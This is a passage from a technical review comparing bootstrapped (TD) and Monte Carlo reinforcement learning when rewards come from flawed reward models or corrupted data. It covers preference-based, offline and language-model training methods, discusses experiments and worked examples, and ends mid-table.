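Lee and colleagues compared PrefPPO with PEBBLE. PrefPPO trains with PPO on recent experience from its own policy. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that learns action values by one-step bootstrapping and reuses stored experience.

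PEBBLE reuses old steps, so it relabels them by replacing every stored score whenever the reward model changes. In the walking task, this happens every 20,000 steps, after the teacher compares new clips. PrefPPO discards its experience after using it, so it has little to relabel.

Relabelling makes the stored rewards consistent, but not necessarily correct. If the newest reward model has a bias, relabelling applies that bias to the agent's entire history.

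PEBBLE outperformed PrefPPO in most of the environments, with the largest gains in tasks where a robot arm handles objects. Both often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. PEBBLE relied more heavily on off-policy bootstrapping, so its results are some evidence that this kind of bootstrapping is not generally the worse choice with a learned reward.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping, though, because PrefPPO bootstraps too. It used λ = 0.9 or 0.92 and a discount factor of 0.99. At λ = 0.9, the weight on later steps in its advantage estimates halves about every six steps, so it is far from Monte Carlo. The two algorithms also differ in how often they reuse data and how they explore. Sensitivity to errors is better measured by how much each algorithm's score drops when an erring teacher replaces a perfect one than by which algorithm scores higher.

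More recent methods focus on the reward model. Because 10% wrong labels can do substantial damage, *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that select clean examples for one another. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) replaces the Bradley–Terry fit with a score for how closely behaviour resembles the preferred clips. However, all the methods it compared got worse when 40% of the labels were wrong.

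### Systematic mistakes by the teacher

Random mistakes are the easier kind to simulate, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the chance of a wrong label depend on the clips. Their main tests used RIME, an algorithm that tries to detect and correct wrong labels. With 30% of labels wrong, the average returns under the true reward were:

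| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs of similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that differ in the force at the joints | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs with nearly equal scores from the reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |

All three patterns did more harm than random mistakes in two of the tasks and less in the third. These results are averages of five runs with standard deviations between 70 and 228, so many of the differences are uncertain. The clearest difference is in HalfCheetah, where mistakes on pairs with nearly equal scores cut the return by more than half. When 40% of the labels were wrong in this way, the HalfCheetah agent learned almost nothing, with a return of 2 compared with 309 for random mistakes.

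Part of the difference may come from RIME's filter, which its developers designed for random mistakes. Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE and two related algorithms that have no filter. In 94% of the HalfCheetah cases, RIME did not come first.

One of the other algorithms, SURF, often came last. It uses its reward model to label extra pairs of clips, then trains the reward model on those labels. Li and colleagues suggest that this could amplify the teacher's errors. If so, it is the same kind of feedback loop that people worry about in bootstrapping, but it occurs in the reward model, before any value estimation.

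The share of wrong labels can be a poor predictor of how much they reduce an agent's return. In one test, a small vision-language model (which takes both images and text) labelled comparisons to train the reward model for a pole-balancing task. It got 45.8% of them wrong, barely better than guessing. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the vision-language model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm, so the reward model still learned to penalise a falling pole.

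This study shows that the pattern of errors matters, but it has no Monte Carlo or on-policy agent for comparison, so it can't show whether bootstrapping makes one pattern worse than another.

### When TD trains the better reward model

Bootstrapping can also train the reward model itself. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, wanted to give robots feedback during a task instead of only at the end. They trained a vision-language model to predict from recent camera images the probability that the attempt would succeed. For their main benchmark, they trained it on 1,600 attempts, including 710 failures.

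Monte Carlo regression trains the model to predict the final outcome from every moment of an attempt. TD uses the model's own prediction one step later as the target, except at the last step, where the target is the outcome. If p is the true probability of success at some moment, the Monte Carlo target averages p, and so does the TD target if the later prediction is accurate. The Monte Carlo target has variance p(1 − p), and the TD target varies less.

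Suppose an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the next movement will change this to 45% or 55%. The Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, while the ideal TD target is 0.45 or 0.55, with a variance of 0.0025.

Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on four sets of simulated tasks:

| Average result | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during an expert demonstration (1 is best) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
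| Predictions fall when the demonstration runs backwards (1 is best) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successes rank above failures (1 is best) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error at the end of an attempt (0 is best) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

TD was far better on the first two measures, but those don't directly measure accuracy. An expert may be almost certain to succeed from the start, in which case a correct prediction would start high and hardly rise. Monte Carlo had the lower error at the end of an attempt, where the outcome is known. None of the four measures shows whether, for example, attempts with a predicted 60% chance of success halfway through succeed 60% of the time.

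Even so, the result fits the theory. The outcomes were mostly labeled correctly but had a lot of randomness, and TD is good at reducing random error. Neither method would have corrected a judge that consistently mistook one kind of failure for a success.

The researchers then used the TD-trained model's predictions as rewards for GRPO, and the robots' success rates rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. GRPO has no critic, but the system still relied on bootstrapping because TD had trained the model that supplied the rewards. Any error TD left in the predictions became a reward error for the policy, and training the policy without a critic couldn't remove it.

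### What a direct test would need

The experiments that compare Monte Carlo with bootstrapping mostly use correct rewards, while those with flawed reward models don't make the comparison:

| Experiment | What is wrong with the rewards | Monte Carlo against bootstrapping? |
|---|---|---|
| *TD or not TD* | Noisy but accurate | Yes, with different horizons |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* | Nothing | No, only 1 to 10 real rewards |
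| Penedones and colleagues | Nothing | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Learned from mostly random mistakes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Learned from systematic mistakes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Random outcomes, mostly correct labels | Yes, for training the reward model |

Adding random noise to correct rewards wouldn't fill the gap. TD often reduces random errors, but with off-policy data it can enlarge systematic ones. An algorithm could therefore do well in a test with random noise and badly with a real reward model, or the other way round.

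A direct test would freeze one learned reward model and vary only λ, with the horizon, discount factor and data source fixed. It would train each agent twice, once on the reward model and once on the true reward. If an agent with λ = 0 scores 60 with the reward model and 70 with the true reward, while one with λ = 1 scores 50 and 55, the bootstrapping agent is better in both cases but loses 10 points to the reward model's errors, twice as many as the other agent. Repeating the test with off-policy data would show whether that loss grows as the theory predicts.

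## Offline datasets with corrupted or wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, every algorithm learns from the same recorded steps, which makes methods easier to compare. Two large studies tested offline algorithms on wrong rewards. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from the datasets rather than the rewards. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced 30% of the rewards with noise, and two bootstrapped methods scored close to zero. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) made every reward wrong, and other bootstrapped methods often did about as well as with the correct rewards.

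### Pessimism

An offline agent can't try an action to check its estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an experiment in which standard off-policy algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had collected it, and more data widened the gap.

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the data don't cover. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula, which with discounting is

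$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\hat E[\hat V(s')] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. Suppose action A averages 0.9 over a few recorded attempts, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and action B averages 0.7 over many, with an uncertainty of 0.1. A pessimistic algorithm subtracts the uncertainty from each average, which gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it picks B. A may in fact be better, but picking B limits how badly the agent can do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that without pessimism the data have to cover every policy the algorithm might consider. With pessimism, the agent can compete with any single policy that the data cover well.

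The penalty depends on the amount of data, not on whether the rewards are right. If a reward model overrates B by 0.3 every time, B's average rises from 0.7 to 1.0 while its uncertainty stays at 0.1.

Bootstrapping also passes penalties back to earlier actions, because the estimate for the next state includes later penalties. Even a well-recorded action therefore gets a low value if it leads outside the data.

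The two studies cover these methods:

| Method | How it stays close to the data | Bootstraps? |
|---|---|---|
| CQL (conservative Q-learning) | Lowers the estimates of actions outside the data | Yes |
| IQL (implicit Q-learning) | Learns values from recorded actions only, then imitates the better ones | Yes |
| RIQL (robust IQL) | Adds several critics and a loss that limits the effect of outliers | Yes |
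| UWMSG | Gives less weight to steps on which its critics disagree | Yes |
| ATAC, PSPI | Train the critic to rate the policy as low as the data plausibly allow | Yes |
| Behaviour cloning | Copies the recorded actions and never reads the rewards | No |
| Decision Transformer | Copies the actions that went with a requested return | No |

IQL avoids taking a maximum over unseen actions by weighting its errors unevenly. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, worth 0 and 1. Ordinary regression would give the state a value of 0.5. A typical IQL setting counts underestimates nine times as much as overestimates, which gives a value of 0.9. This is close to the value of the best recorded action, and IQL reaches it without estimating the value of any unrecorded action.

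### The Decision Transformer

The Decision Transformer method labels each step of a recorded episode with its *return-to-go*, the undiscounted sum of the rewards from that step to the end. It then trains a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded action from recent returns-to-go, states and actions. To use the trained model, a developer specifies a high return, and the model outputs the actions it has learned to associate with that return.

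The model therefore receives rewards as complete returns, as in Monte Carlo estimation, and no value estimate serves as a target. This doesn't protect the model from a systematic reward error. Suppose one recorded episode has a true return of 80 and another has 50, but the reward model overrates the second by 40. If a user then requests a return of 90, the model imitates the worse episode.

### When 30% of the rewards are noise

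Xu and colleagues chose 30% of the steps at random and replaced each of their rewards with a random number between −30 and 30. They used such large numbers because offline algorithms tend to cope with smaller ones. To see what happens when data are scarce, they cut three locomotion datasets to 10% of their size and three datasets for a robotic hand to 1%, which left 50 expert demonstrations for each hand task. Three kitchen datasets, which were already limited, stayed whole. On the scale they used, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. These are the averages:

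| Method | Locomotion | Kitchen | Robotic hand | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 24.2 | 44.6 | 83.8 | 50.9 |
| Behaviour cloning | 10.6 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 38.9 |
| RIQL | 18.6 | 46.3 | 39.1 | 34.7 |
| CQL | 11.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 3.8 |
| UWMSG | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

Xu and colleagues see this as a weakness of TD methods when data are limited. The table doesn't show that bootstrapping magnified the reward errors, however. Cloning never uses the rewards, so it would also score 38.9 on clean data. CQL scored only 3.8 on the same corrupted data, so it has some problem besides wrong rewards. It did no better when the rewards were correct and the states were noisy instead, averaging 2.8. On HalfCheetah, one of the locomotion tasks, CQL had the highest score of all eight methods despite the corrupted rewards.

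RIQL's average is also misleading, because RIQL outperformed cloning on the locomotion and kitchen tasks and fell behind only on the hand tasks, where the data come from experts and cloning is hard to beat.

The type and amount of data matter too. Xu and colleagues ran the same reward corruption on other versions of the locomotion datasets:

| Data | Decision Transformer | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the replay data (experience saved while training a policy) | 24.2 | 18.6 |
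| 2% of a moderately good policy's data | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| 2% of an expert's data | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| All of the replay data | 52.3 | 60.4 |

The Decision Transformer is clearly ahead only in the first row. With all the replay data, RIQL leads by eight points, and Xu and colleagues suspect that it needed longer training to reach its best performance.

To measure the harm from the corruption itself, one needs scores on clean data. Li and colleagues trained several of the same methods on the full replay datasets with correct rewards, which allows a rough comparison:

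| Method | Correct rewards (Li and colleagues) | 30% noise (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 27.3 | 28.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 59.6 | 52.3 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 37.2 |
| IQL (left), RIQL (right) | 54.1 | 60.4 |

The two cloning scores are nearly equal, as they should be, which suggests that the two sets of experiments are comparable. CQL loses 30 points and the Decision Transformer loses 7. Some of CQL's loss may be due to tuning, because Li and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset. But RIQL also bootstraps, and it scored higher with 30% of its rewards wrong than ordinary IQL did with correct ones. So CQL's sensitivity to this noise isn't a general property of bootstrapping.

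The choice of network explains part of the Decision Transformer's lead on small datasets. When Xu and colleagues gave RIQL's policy the same kind of Transformer, its scores rose considerably, especially on the hand tasks, but the change didn't help UWMSG.

### Why this noise is a mild test of reward error

The false rewards average zero, so the expected reward at any step is 0.7 times the true one, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. With unlimited data the corruption would therefore do no harm, and all the damage comes from noise that a finite dataset can't average out. In a second version, which they call adversarial, Xu and colleagues reversed the sign of 30% of the rewards. Even then, the expected reward is 0.4 times the true one, so the ranking is again unchanged. The Decision Transformer averaged 54.7 in this version, slightly more than with random noise.

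Summing rewards reduces the relative effect of this kind of error. The noise in a single reward has a standard deviation of about 9.5, while the hopper, a one-legged robot, earns 1 point per step for staying upright plus a bonus for speed. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the summed noise grows to only about 300, while the points for staying upright add up to 1,000. A return-to-go can therefore separate long episodes from short ones even though the individual rewards are almost useless. Summing would not help if a reward model overrated every step of one kind of behaviour by 1, because those errors would also add up to 1,000.

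Xu and colleagues also built a *Robust Decision Transformer*, which averaged 63.5 with random reward noise. During training it randomly switches off some of its internal features, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one input. It also predicts the rewards as well as the actions, and gives less weight to recorded values that differ from its predictions. If δ is the size of the difference, the weight is

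$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2}$$

With β = 1, a difference of 0.1 leaves the weight at 0.99 and a difference of 2 reduces it to 0.02. Halfway through training, the method starts replacing the most extreme outliers with its own predictions and recalculating the returns. The weighting helped most, particularly against wrong rewards.

These techniques work because the false rewards differ sharply from the rewards of similar samples, whereas a reward model's bias is usually consistent across them. If the model gives extra points to every long answer, a network can learn to predict those points from length, so δ stays small and the method keeps the biased scores.

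### When every reward is wrong

Li and colleagues tested much more extreme systematic errors. They trained about 16,000 agents, some with correct rewards and the rest with one of three replacements: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The agents used ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL or the Decision Transformer on locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks.

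Some of the results are startling. On one hopper dataset, ATAC scored higher with reversed rewards than with correct ones. On the walker, a two-legged robot, CQL collapsed with wrong rewards on every dataset except the expert's. The researchers had made another change at the same time, however. For the hopper and the walker, they removed the last step of every recorded fall when they trained on wrong rewards. They also ran a control with the falls removed and the rewards correct, which is in the second column of scores:

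| Dataset and method | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately good policy: ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, replay data: ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, moderately good policy: ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, moderately good policy: IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
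| Walker, moderately good policy: CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |
| HalfCheetah, moderate and expert policies: ATAC | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

With the falls removed from the walker data, CQL scored 2.1 even when every reward was correct, so wrong rewards explain little of its failure. Li and colleagues suggest that the target network becomes less stable when no episode has an ending, because the correct value is known at an ending. This fits Hoppe and Toussaint's finding that value estimates vary most in loops with no path to an ending. IQL had the same problem to a lesser degree, and on these data it did better with wrong rewards than with correct ones.

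ATAC's score barely changed when the falls were removed, so the remaining columns measure the effect of the rewards for ATAC. That effect ranges from none on the first hopper dataset to a loss of about half the score on HalfCheetah.

### Why staying within the data can be enough

Li and colleagues call the mechanism a "survival instinct". Pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations that the data cover, whatever the rewards are.

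Suppose the reversed reward is −1 for every step that the hopper stays upright. With γ = 0.99, staying upright forever is worth −100. An agent that falls after ten steps collects −9.6 and then reaches a state that the data don't cover. If the algorithm gives that state the most pessimistic value that Li and colleagues allowed for such rewards, −200, falling is worth

$$-9.6 + 0.99^{10} \times (-200) \approx -190$$

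Staying upright is the better choice, even though the reward penalises it.

Removing the falls from the data also mattered in this example. If the data had included the end of each fall, the algorithm would have assigned that end a value of zero, because nothing follows it. Falling would then have been worth −9.6 and staying upright −100, so a perfect learner would have fallen over as soon as possible. A negative constant error produces the same preference for ending episodes.

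The agent needs bootstrapping, or some other way of planning ahead, to avoid the fall in time. Cloning also takes recorded actions, but some of those actions lead to states where the recording stops. Li and colleagues tested a pessimistic tabular algorithm in a small grid world, using data in which episodes ended early if the agent touched lava, while successful ones stayed at the goal. The algorithm reached the goal with all three wrong rewards, and cloning didn't. Bootstrapping had passed the penalty for leaving the data to earlier steps, where the agent could still avoid it, in the same way that it passes on reward errors.

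Staying within the data helps only if it leads to good behaviour. Li and colleagues call this condition *positive bias* and define it over the policies that never leave the recorded states and actions. The data have a positive bias if, for every wrong reward in the class being considered, the best and nearly best of these policies under that reward are all close to optimal under the true reward. Li and colleagues prove that if the data also cover an optimal policy, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from any of those rewards. They show this for ATAC and PSPI, among others, but not for CQL or IQL.

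Data from an optimal policy meet the condition for any reward, because the only way to stay within such data is to copy that policy. On the expert datasets for the walker and HalfCheetah, all five methods stayed close to expert level when trained with wrong rewards. Many hopper and walker datasets also approximately meet the condition, because recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer episodes have higher returns.

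HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs. Good and bad policies both stay within the data, so the agent needs the reward to tell them apart. On the dataset that mixes moderate and expert policies, ATAC and PSPI scored lower than behavior cloning (67.9) with every wrong reward.

The hopper's replay data come from many different policies, and here too an agent can behave in several ways without leaving the data. ATAC's score on these data fell from 99.4 to between 48 and 77. More varied data usually improve the best policy an offline agent can learn, but Li and colleagues point out that they also make the agent more dependent on an accurate reward.

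A developer can estimate a dataset's bias by training on it with each of the three wrong rewards. Li and colleagues divide the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three results. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's gap is 8.5 on the first hopper dataset and 59 on the HalfCheetah dataset, which gives estimates of 100/8.5 ≈ 12 and 100/59 ≈ 1.7.

The robot-arm results have a similar explanation. Li and colleagues marked success as the end of an episode, which the algorithms treat as staying at the goal forever, and cut failures off after 500 steps. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with correct rewards and 92% with reversed ones, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. In the original version of these tasks, successes and failures last equally long, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias.

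The researchers also used the true reward to choose the degree of pessimism. For each dataset and each wrong reward, they picked the setting with the best true score in a trial run. A developer with only a flawed reward model couldn't do that.

### Robust to the reward, or indifferent to it

Li and colleagues found that the Decision Transformer was mostly insensitive to its rewards. They didn't tune it for each reward, so its results are free of the tuning problem:

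| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, moderately good policy | 53.3 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Hopper, replay data | 26.7 | 84.0 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Walker, replay data | 19.3 | 56.3 | 53.9 | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| HalfCheetah, moderate and expert policies | 67.9 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 78.3 |

When every reward is zero, every return-to-go is also zero, so the model has no information about which episodes were good. It still scored 53.9 on the walker's replay data, while cloning scored 19.3. Most of the model's lead over cloning on this data therefore can't come from the returns. It may come from the larger network, the previous steps included in the input, or the input that gives the current position in the episode, since only episodes without an early fall contain late steps.

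In the reversed case, Li and colleagues requested a return typical of the top 10% of episodes ranked by the reversed reward, which are the worst episodes by the true reward. The walker still scored 53.5, so the requested return had little effect on the model's behavior.

An agent that ignores its reward is largely protected from reward errors, but it also can't learn much from a correct reward. If the data contained mostly bad behaviour, changing the reward would barely improve the agent. Li and colleagues similarly warn that, because of the survival instinct, an offline agent can pick up social biases from its data that relabelling with a different reward may not remove.

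A fair test of robustness would therefore also report how much an algorithm gains from a correct reward. With the falls removed, ATAC gained nothing over a zero reward on the first hopper dataset, so its robustness there involved no trade-off and is little evidence of how it uses rewards. It gained 34 points on the hopper's replay data and 45 on HalfCheetah, which are also the datasets where wrong rewards hurt it most.

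A high score on Xu and colleagues' hand tasks is also weak evidence that an algorithm can learn from corrupted rewards, because cloning scored 69.7 on them using 50 expert demonstrations and no rewards.

### Newer methods for corrupted data

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ADG*, repair the dataset before training. They use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, to find corrupted steps and reconstruct them from the surrounding steps. In their experiments they corrupted states, actions and rewards together, so their results don't isolate reward errors. Repair raised RIQL's average from 22.9 to 37.0 and the Decision Transformer's from 32.7 to 41.0.

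On the full locomotion datasets, CQL's score rose from about 0 to 25 after repair, so corruption had caused much of its failure there. On the small hand datasets it stayed at about 0, which again suggests another cause. Liu and colleagues also found that deleting the corrupted steps wasn't enough. The Decision Transformer in particular needs complete episodes, as does any method based on whole returns.

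Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, leave the data unchanged and alter how the value network learns. At each update, their method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, calculates the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. The aim is to find value estimates that change little when the weights change slightly. With random corruption, the average score rose from 34.5 to 44.4 for IQL and from 34.0 to 39.5 for RIQL, its robust version. IQL scored at least as well as RIQL on average, both with and without the change. RIQL got worse in four of the twelve comparisons, each an average of three runs, although Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent.

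*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) estimates rewards from human preferences when someone has corrupted a fraction ε of the data. One step of its method has an error proportional to √ε, so four times as much corruption doubles the error. The theoretical guarantees are weaker if the data don't cover all behaviour evenly, and the algorithm needs an extra term to account for both the corruption and the uneven coverage.

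Pessimism can also apply directly to the reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to reproduce the internal features of a fixed network on typical responses from a language model. The small network's prediction error is larger on unusual responses, and the method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward model's score before picking the best of several responses. Like Zhang, Ton and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity, this penalty misses a bias that appears throughout typical responses.

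Pessimism about the reward can also leave an agent with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a new prompt with two candidate responses, where the training data are equally consistent with the first being good and the second bad, or the reverse. A pessimistic rule gives each response the lowest score it gets under any reward function consistent with the data, so both get zero even though one of them is certainly good.

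## How language-model training recipes pass reward error into the update

Reinforcement learning usually trains a language model on responses it has recently generated, with one score for each finished response. In their survey of current methods, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that the discount factor is commonly 1 and that most methods take a few update steps on each batch of responses and then discard it.

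Language-model training recipes lack most of the conditions under which bootstrapping enlarges a reward error. The data are nearly on-policy, few methods use Q-learning's maximum over actions, and each response gets a single undiscounted score, so nothing adds up over steps. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, point out that the setting amounts to a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision. The prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the score is the reward. A bandit has no next state to bootstrap from. Bootstrapping enters only when an algorithm splits the response into tokens and uses a critic to give each token its own advantage, as PPO normally does.

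### What the score and the critic each contribute

PPO computes its advantages with generalised advantage estimation. Suppose a response has T tokens, the score R arrives with the last one, and γ = 1. Let V_t be the critic's estimate just before token t. No reward arrives before the end, so the one-step errors are

$$\delta_t = V_{t+1} - V_t \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - V_T$$

The advantage of token t is $\delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\delta_T$. Each later estimate appears in this sum twice, once added and once subtracted. Collecting the terms gives

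$$A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}R \;-\; V_t$$

At λ = 1 the advantage reduces to R − V_t. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors cancel on average. Suppose the model picks the first of two possible tokens 80% of the time, and the critic's estimate is too low by b, which makes both tokens' advantages too high by b. The error pushes the first token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) up by 0.2b when the model samples that token and down by 0.8b when it samples the second. The average push is 0.8 × 0.2b − 0.2 × 0.8b = 0.

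Critic errors make individual updates noisier. If half of the responses score 1 and half score 0, a correct critic estimates 0.5 and the squared advantage averages 0.25. If the critic is off by 0.5, that average doubles to 0.5.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove the general result that at λ = 1 the advantage estimate is unbiased however wrong the critic is, and that a λ below 1 adds bias only if the critic is inaccurate. A discount factor below 1 adds bias even with a perfect critic, which is a good reason to leave it at 1 here. With γ = 0.99, only 0.004% of a 1,000-token response's score would count at the first token.

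"Unbiased" means unbiased for the scores the algorithm receives. If the reward model's score for a response is too high by e, then at λ = 1 the advantage of every token in that response is also too high by e, and the average update is the same as it would be if the wrong scores were correct.

Below 1, the score's weight shrinks with distance from the end:

| Position of the token | Weight of the score at λ = 0.95 | At λ = 0.99 |
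|---|---|---|
| Last | 100% | 100% |
| 20th from the end | 38% | 83% |
| 100th from the end | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000th from the end | Practically 0 | 0.004% |

At λ = 0.95, the actual score has a weight of 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.6%, in the return estimate for a token 100 steps from the end. The critic's later estimates supply the other 99.4%. The token's advantage still contains some of the reward model's error, because the critic learned from the same reward model and predicts part of that error. It also contains the critic's own mistakes.

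### A critic that rises along the response

Suppose every response to a prompt truly scores 0, but the critic's estimate starts at 0 and wrongly rises by 0.001 with each token. At λ = 0.95, a token far from the end gets

$$0.001 \times (1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.001}{0.05} = 0.02$$

After 1,000 tokens the critic predicts about 1, but the response scores 0, so the last one-step error is about −1. That correction reaches only the tokens near the end, so the last 77 tokens get negative advantages and the other 923 get positive ones.

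The effect on length is larger than 0.02 suggests, because the model also learns from responses that stop. Before the 501st token the critic's estimate is 0.5:

| Choice at the 501st token | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue for several hundred tokens | 0.02 | −0.5 |
| Stop | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At λ = 1 the two choices are equal, as they should be. At λ = 0.95 the update favours continuing by 0.52, even though no score favoured length. This happens because, in Schulman and colleagues' interpretation of the critic as reward shaping, each rise in the critic's estimate acts as a small reward. At λ = 1 the rises and the final correction cancel exactly, but a λ below 1 works as an extra discount, so a token gets credit for the next few rises and almost none of the later correction.

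Further training should flatten such a critic, but PPO normally uses the same λ for the critic's targets, which slows the process. At λ = 0.95, a target extends about 20 tokens ahead on average, so a correction needs roughly 50 rounds of fitting to get from the end of a 1,000-token response to its beginning. With λ = 1 in the critic's targets, every token's target is the actual score from the first round.

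In one real training run, a critic whose estimates rose along the response led to shorter responses. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of length. Following common practice, they started the critic from a reward model's weights. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's estimates rose along the response. The earliest tokens got the most inflated advantages, output length collapsed, and accuracy fell.

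Yuan and colleagues conclude that the inflated advantages led the model to favour tokens early in a response. The critic's level may also have contributed, because the advantage of stopping, R − V_t, depends on that level as well as on the critic's slope. If the critic in the example above started at −2 instead of 0, stopping at the 501st token would have an advantage of 1.5, and continuing would still have an advantage of 0.02.

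The reward model affected the policy even though it scored no responses in the run. The critic started from the reward model's weights and inherited its tendency to give unfinished text low scores. Training the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy before the main run eliminated the collapse.

### Errors that a critic filters out

Bootstrapping can also keep a reward error from affecting most of a response. Suppose small differences in wording move the reward model's score up or down by 0.5 in ways that the critic can't predict. At λ = 1, every token's advantage includes the full 0.5. At λ = 0.95, that error contributes only 0.003 to the advantage of a token 100 steps from the end, and the critic supplies a smoother estimate because it has averaged over many responses. Over a 1,000-token response, the total weight on this error falls by 98%.

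The same filter removes real information that the critic fails to predict. If a model makes an algebra mistake 500 tokens before the end and the critic's value estimates don't reflect it, the low final score has almost no effect on the mistaken tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a widely copied reasoning model, argues that long reasoning makes the critic's predictions especially hard, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote.

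Predictable reward-model errors pass directly into the policy update. Suppose the reward model adds 0.3 to any response with a bulleted list, and 20% of responses have one. Before the response has a format, an accurate critic's value estimate includes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the bonus. The token that starts a list raises this to 0.3, so at λ = 0 it gets an advantage of 0.24 from the bonus alone. At λ = 1 the token's average advantage is the same, but the rest of the response adds noise. A better critic therefore gives the policy a less noisy signal for exploiting the reward model.

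In *OPPO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe assigning credit to tokens as dividing a fixed budget. With exact values and λ = 0, the advantages of all the tokens sum to R − V₀, the score minus the value of the prompt. Dividing the budget differently doesn't remove a reward error from R.

Another way to get a separate advantage for each token is to restart the model from partial responses and average the scores of several continuations. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes one such method, VinePPO, which needs no critic. The averaging smooths out erratic scores, much as a critic would, but leaves systematic errors in place. It also requires generating much more text.

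### The case for REINFORCE

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that language models don't need the critic. Bootstrapping is useful when complete returns vary too much to learn from, as they often do with a randomly initialised policy. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, so updates are much less erratic. Ahmadian and colleagues also see no reason to estimate the value of unfinished responses, since the reward model scores only finished ones.

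Their experiments support the argument. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on dialogue with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward decreased as λ decreased. PPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can move the policy, affected the loss less than 5% of the time, which suggests that the data stayed close to on-policy.

They recommend RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples k responses to each prompt and uses the average score of the others as the baseline for each one:

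$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

Every token in response i gets this advantage. The baseline doesn't depend on response i, so it adds no bias, for the same reason that a critic adds none at λ = 1. With four responses, a reward error of 0.3 on one of them raises its advantage by 0.3 and lowers the advantage of each of the other three by 0.1.

Ahmadian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained models' outputs with reference responses. These are the percentages of comparisons that each method won, on one summarisation dataset and on dialogue with two base models:

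| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
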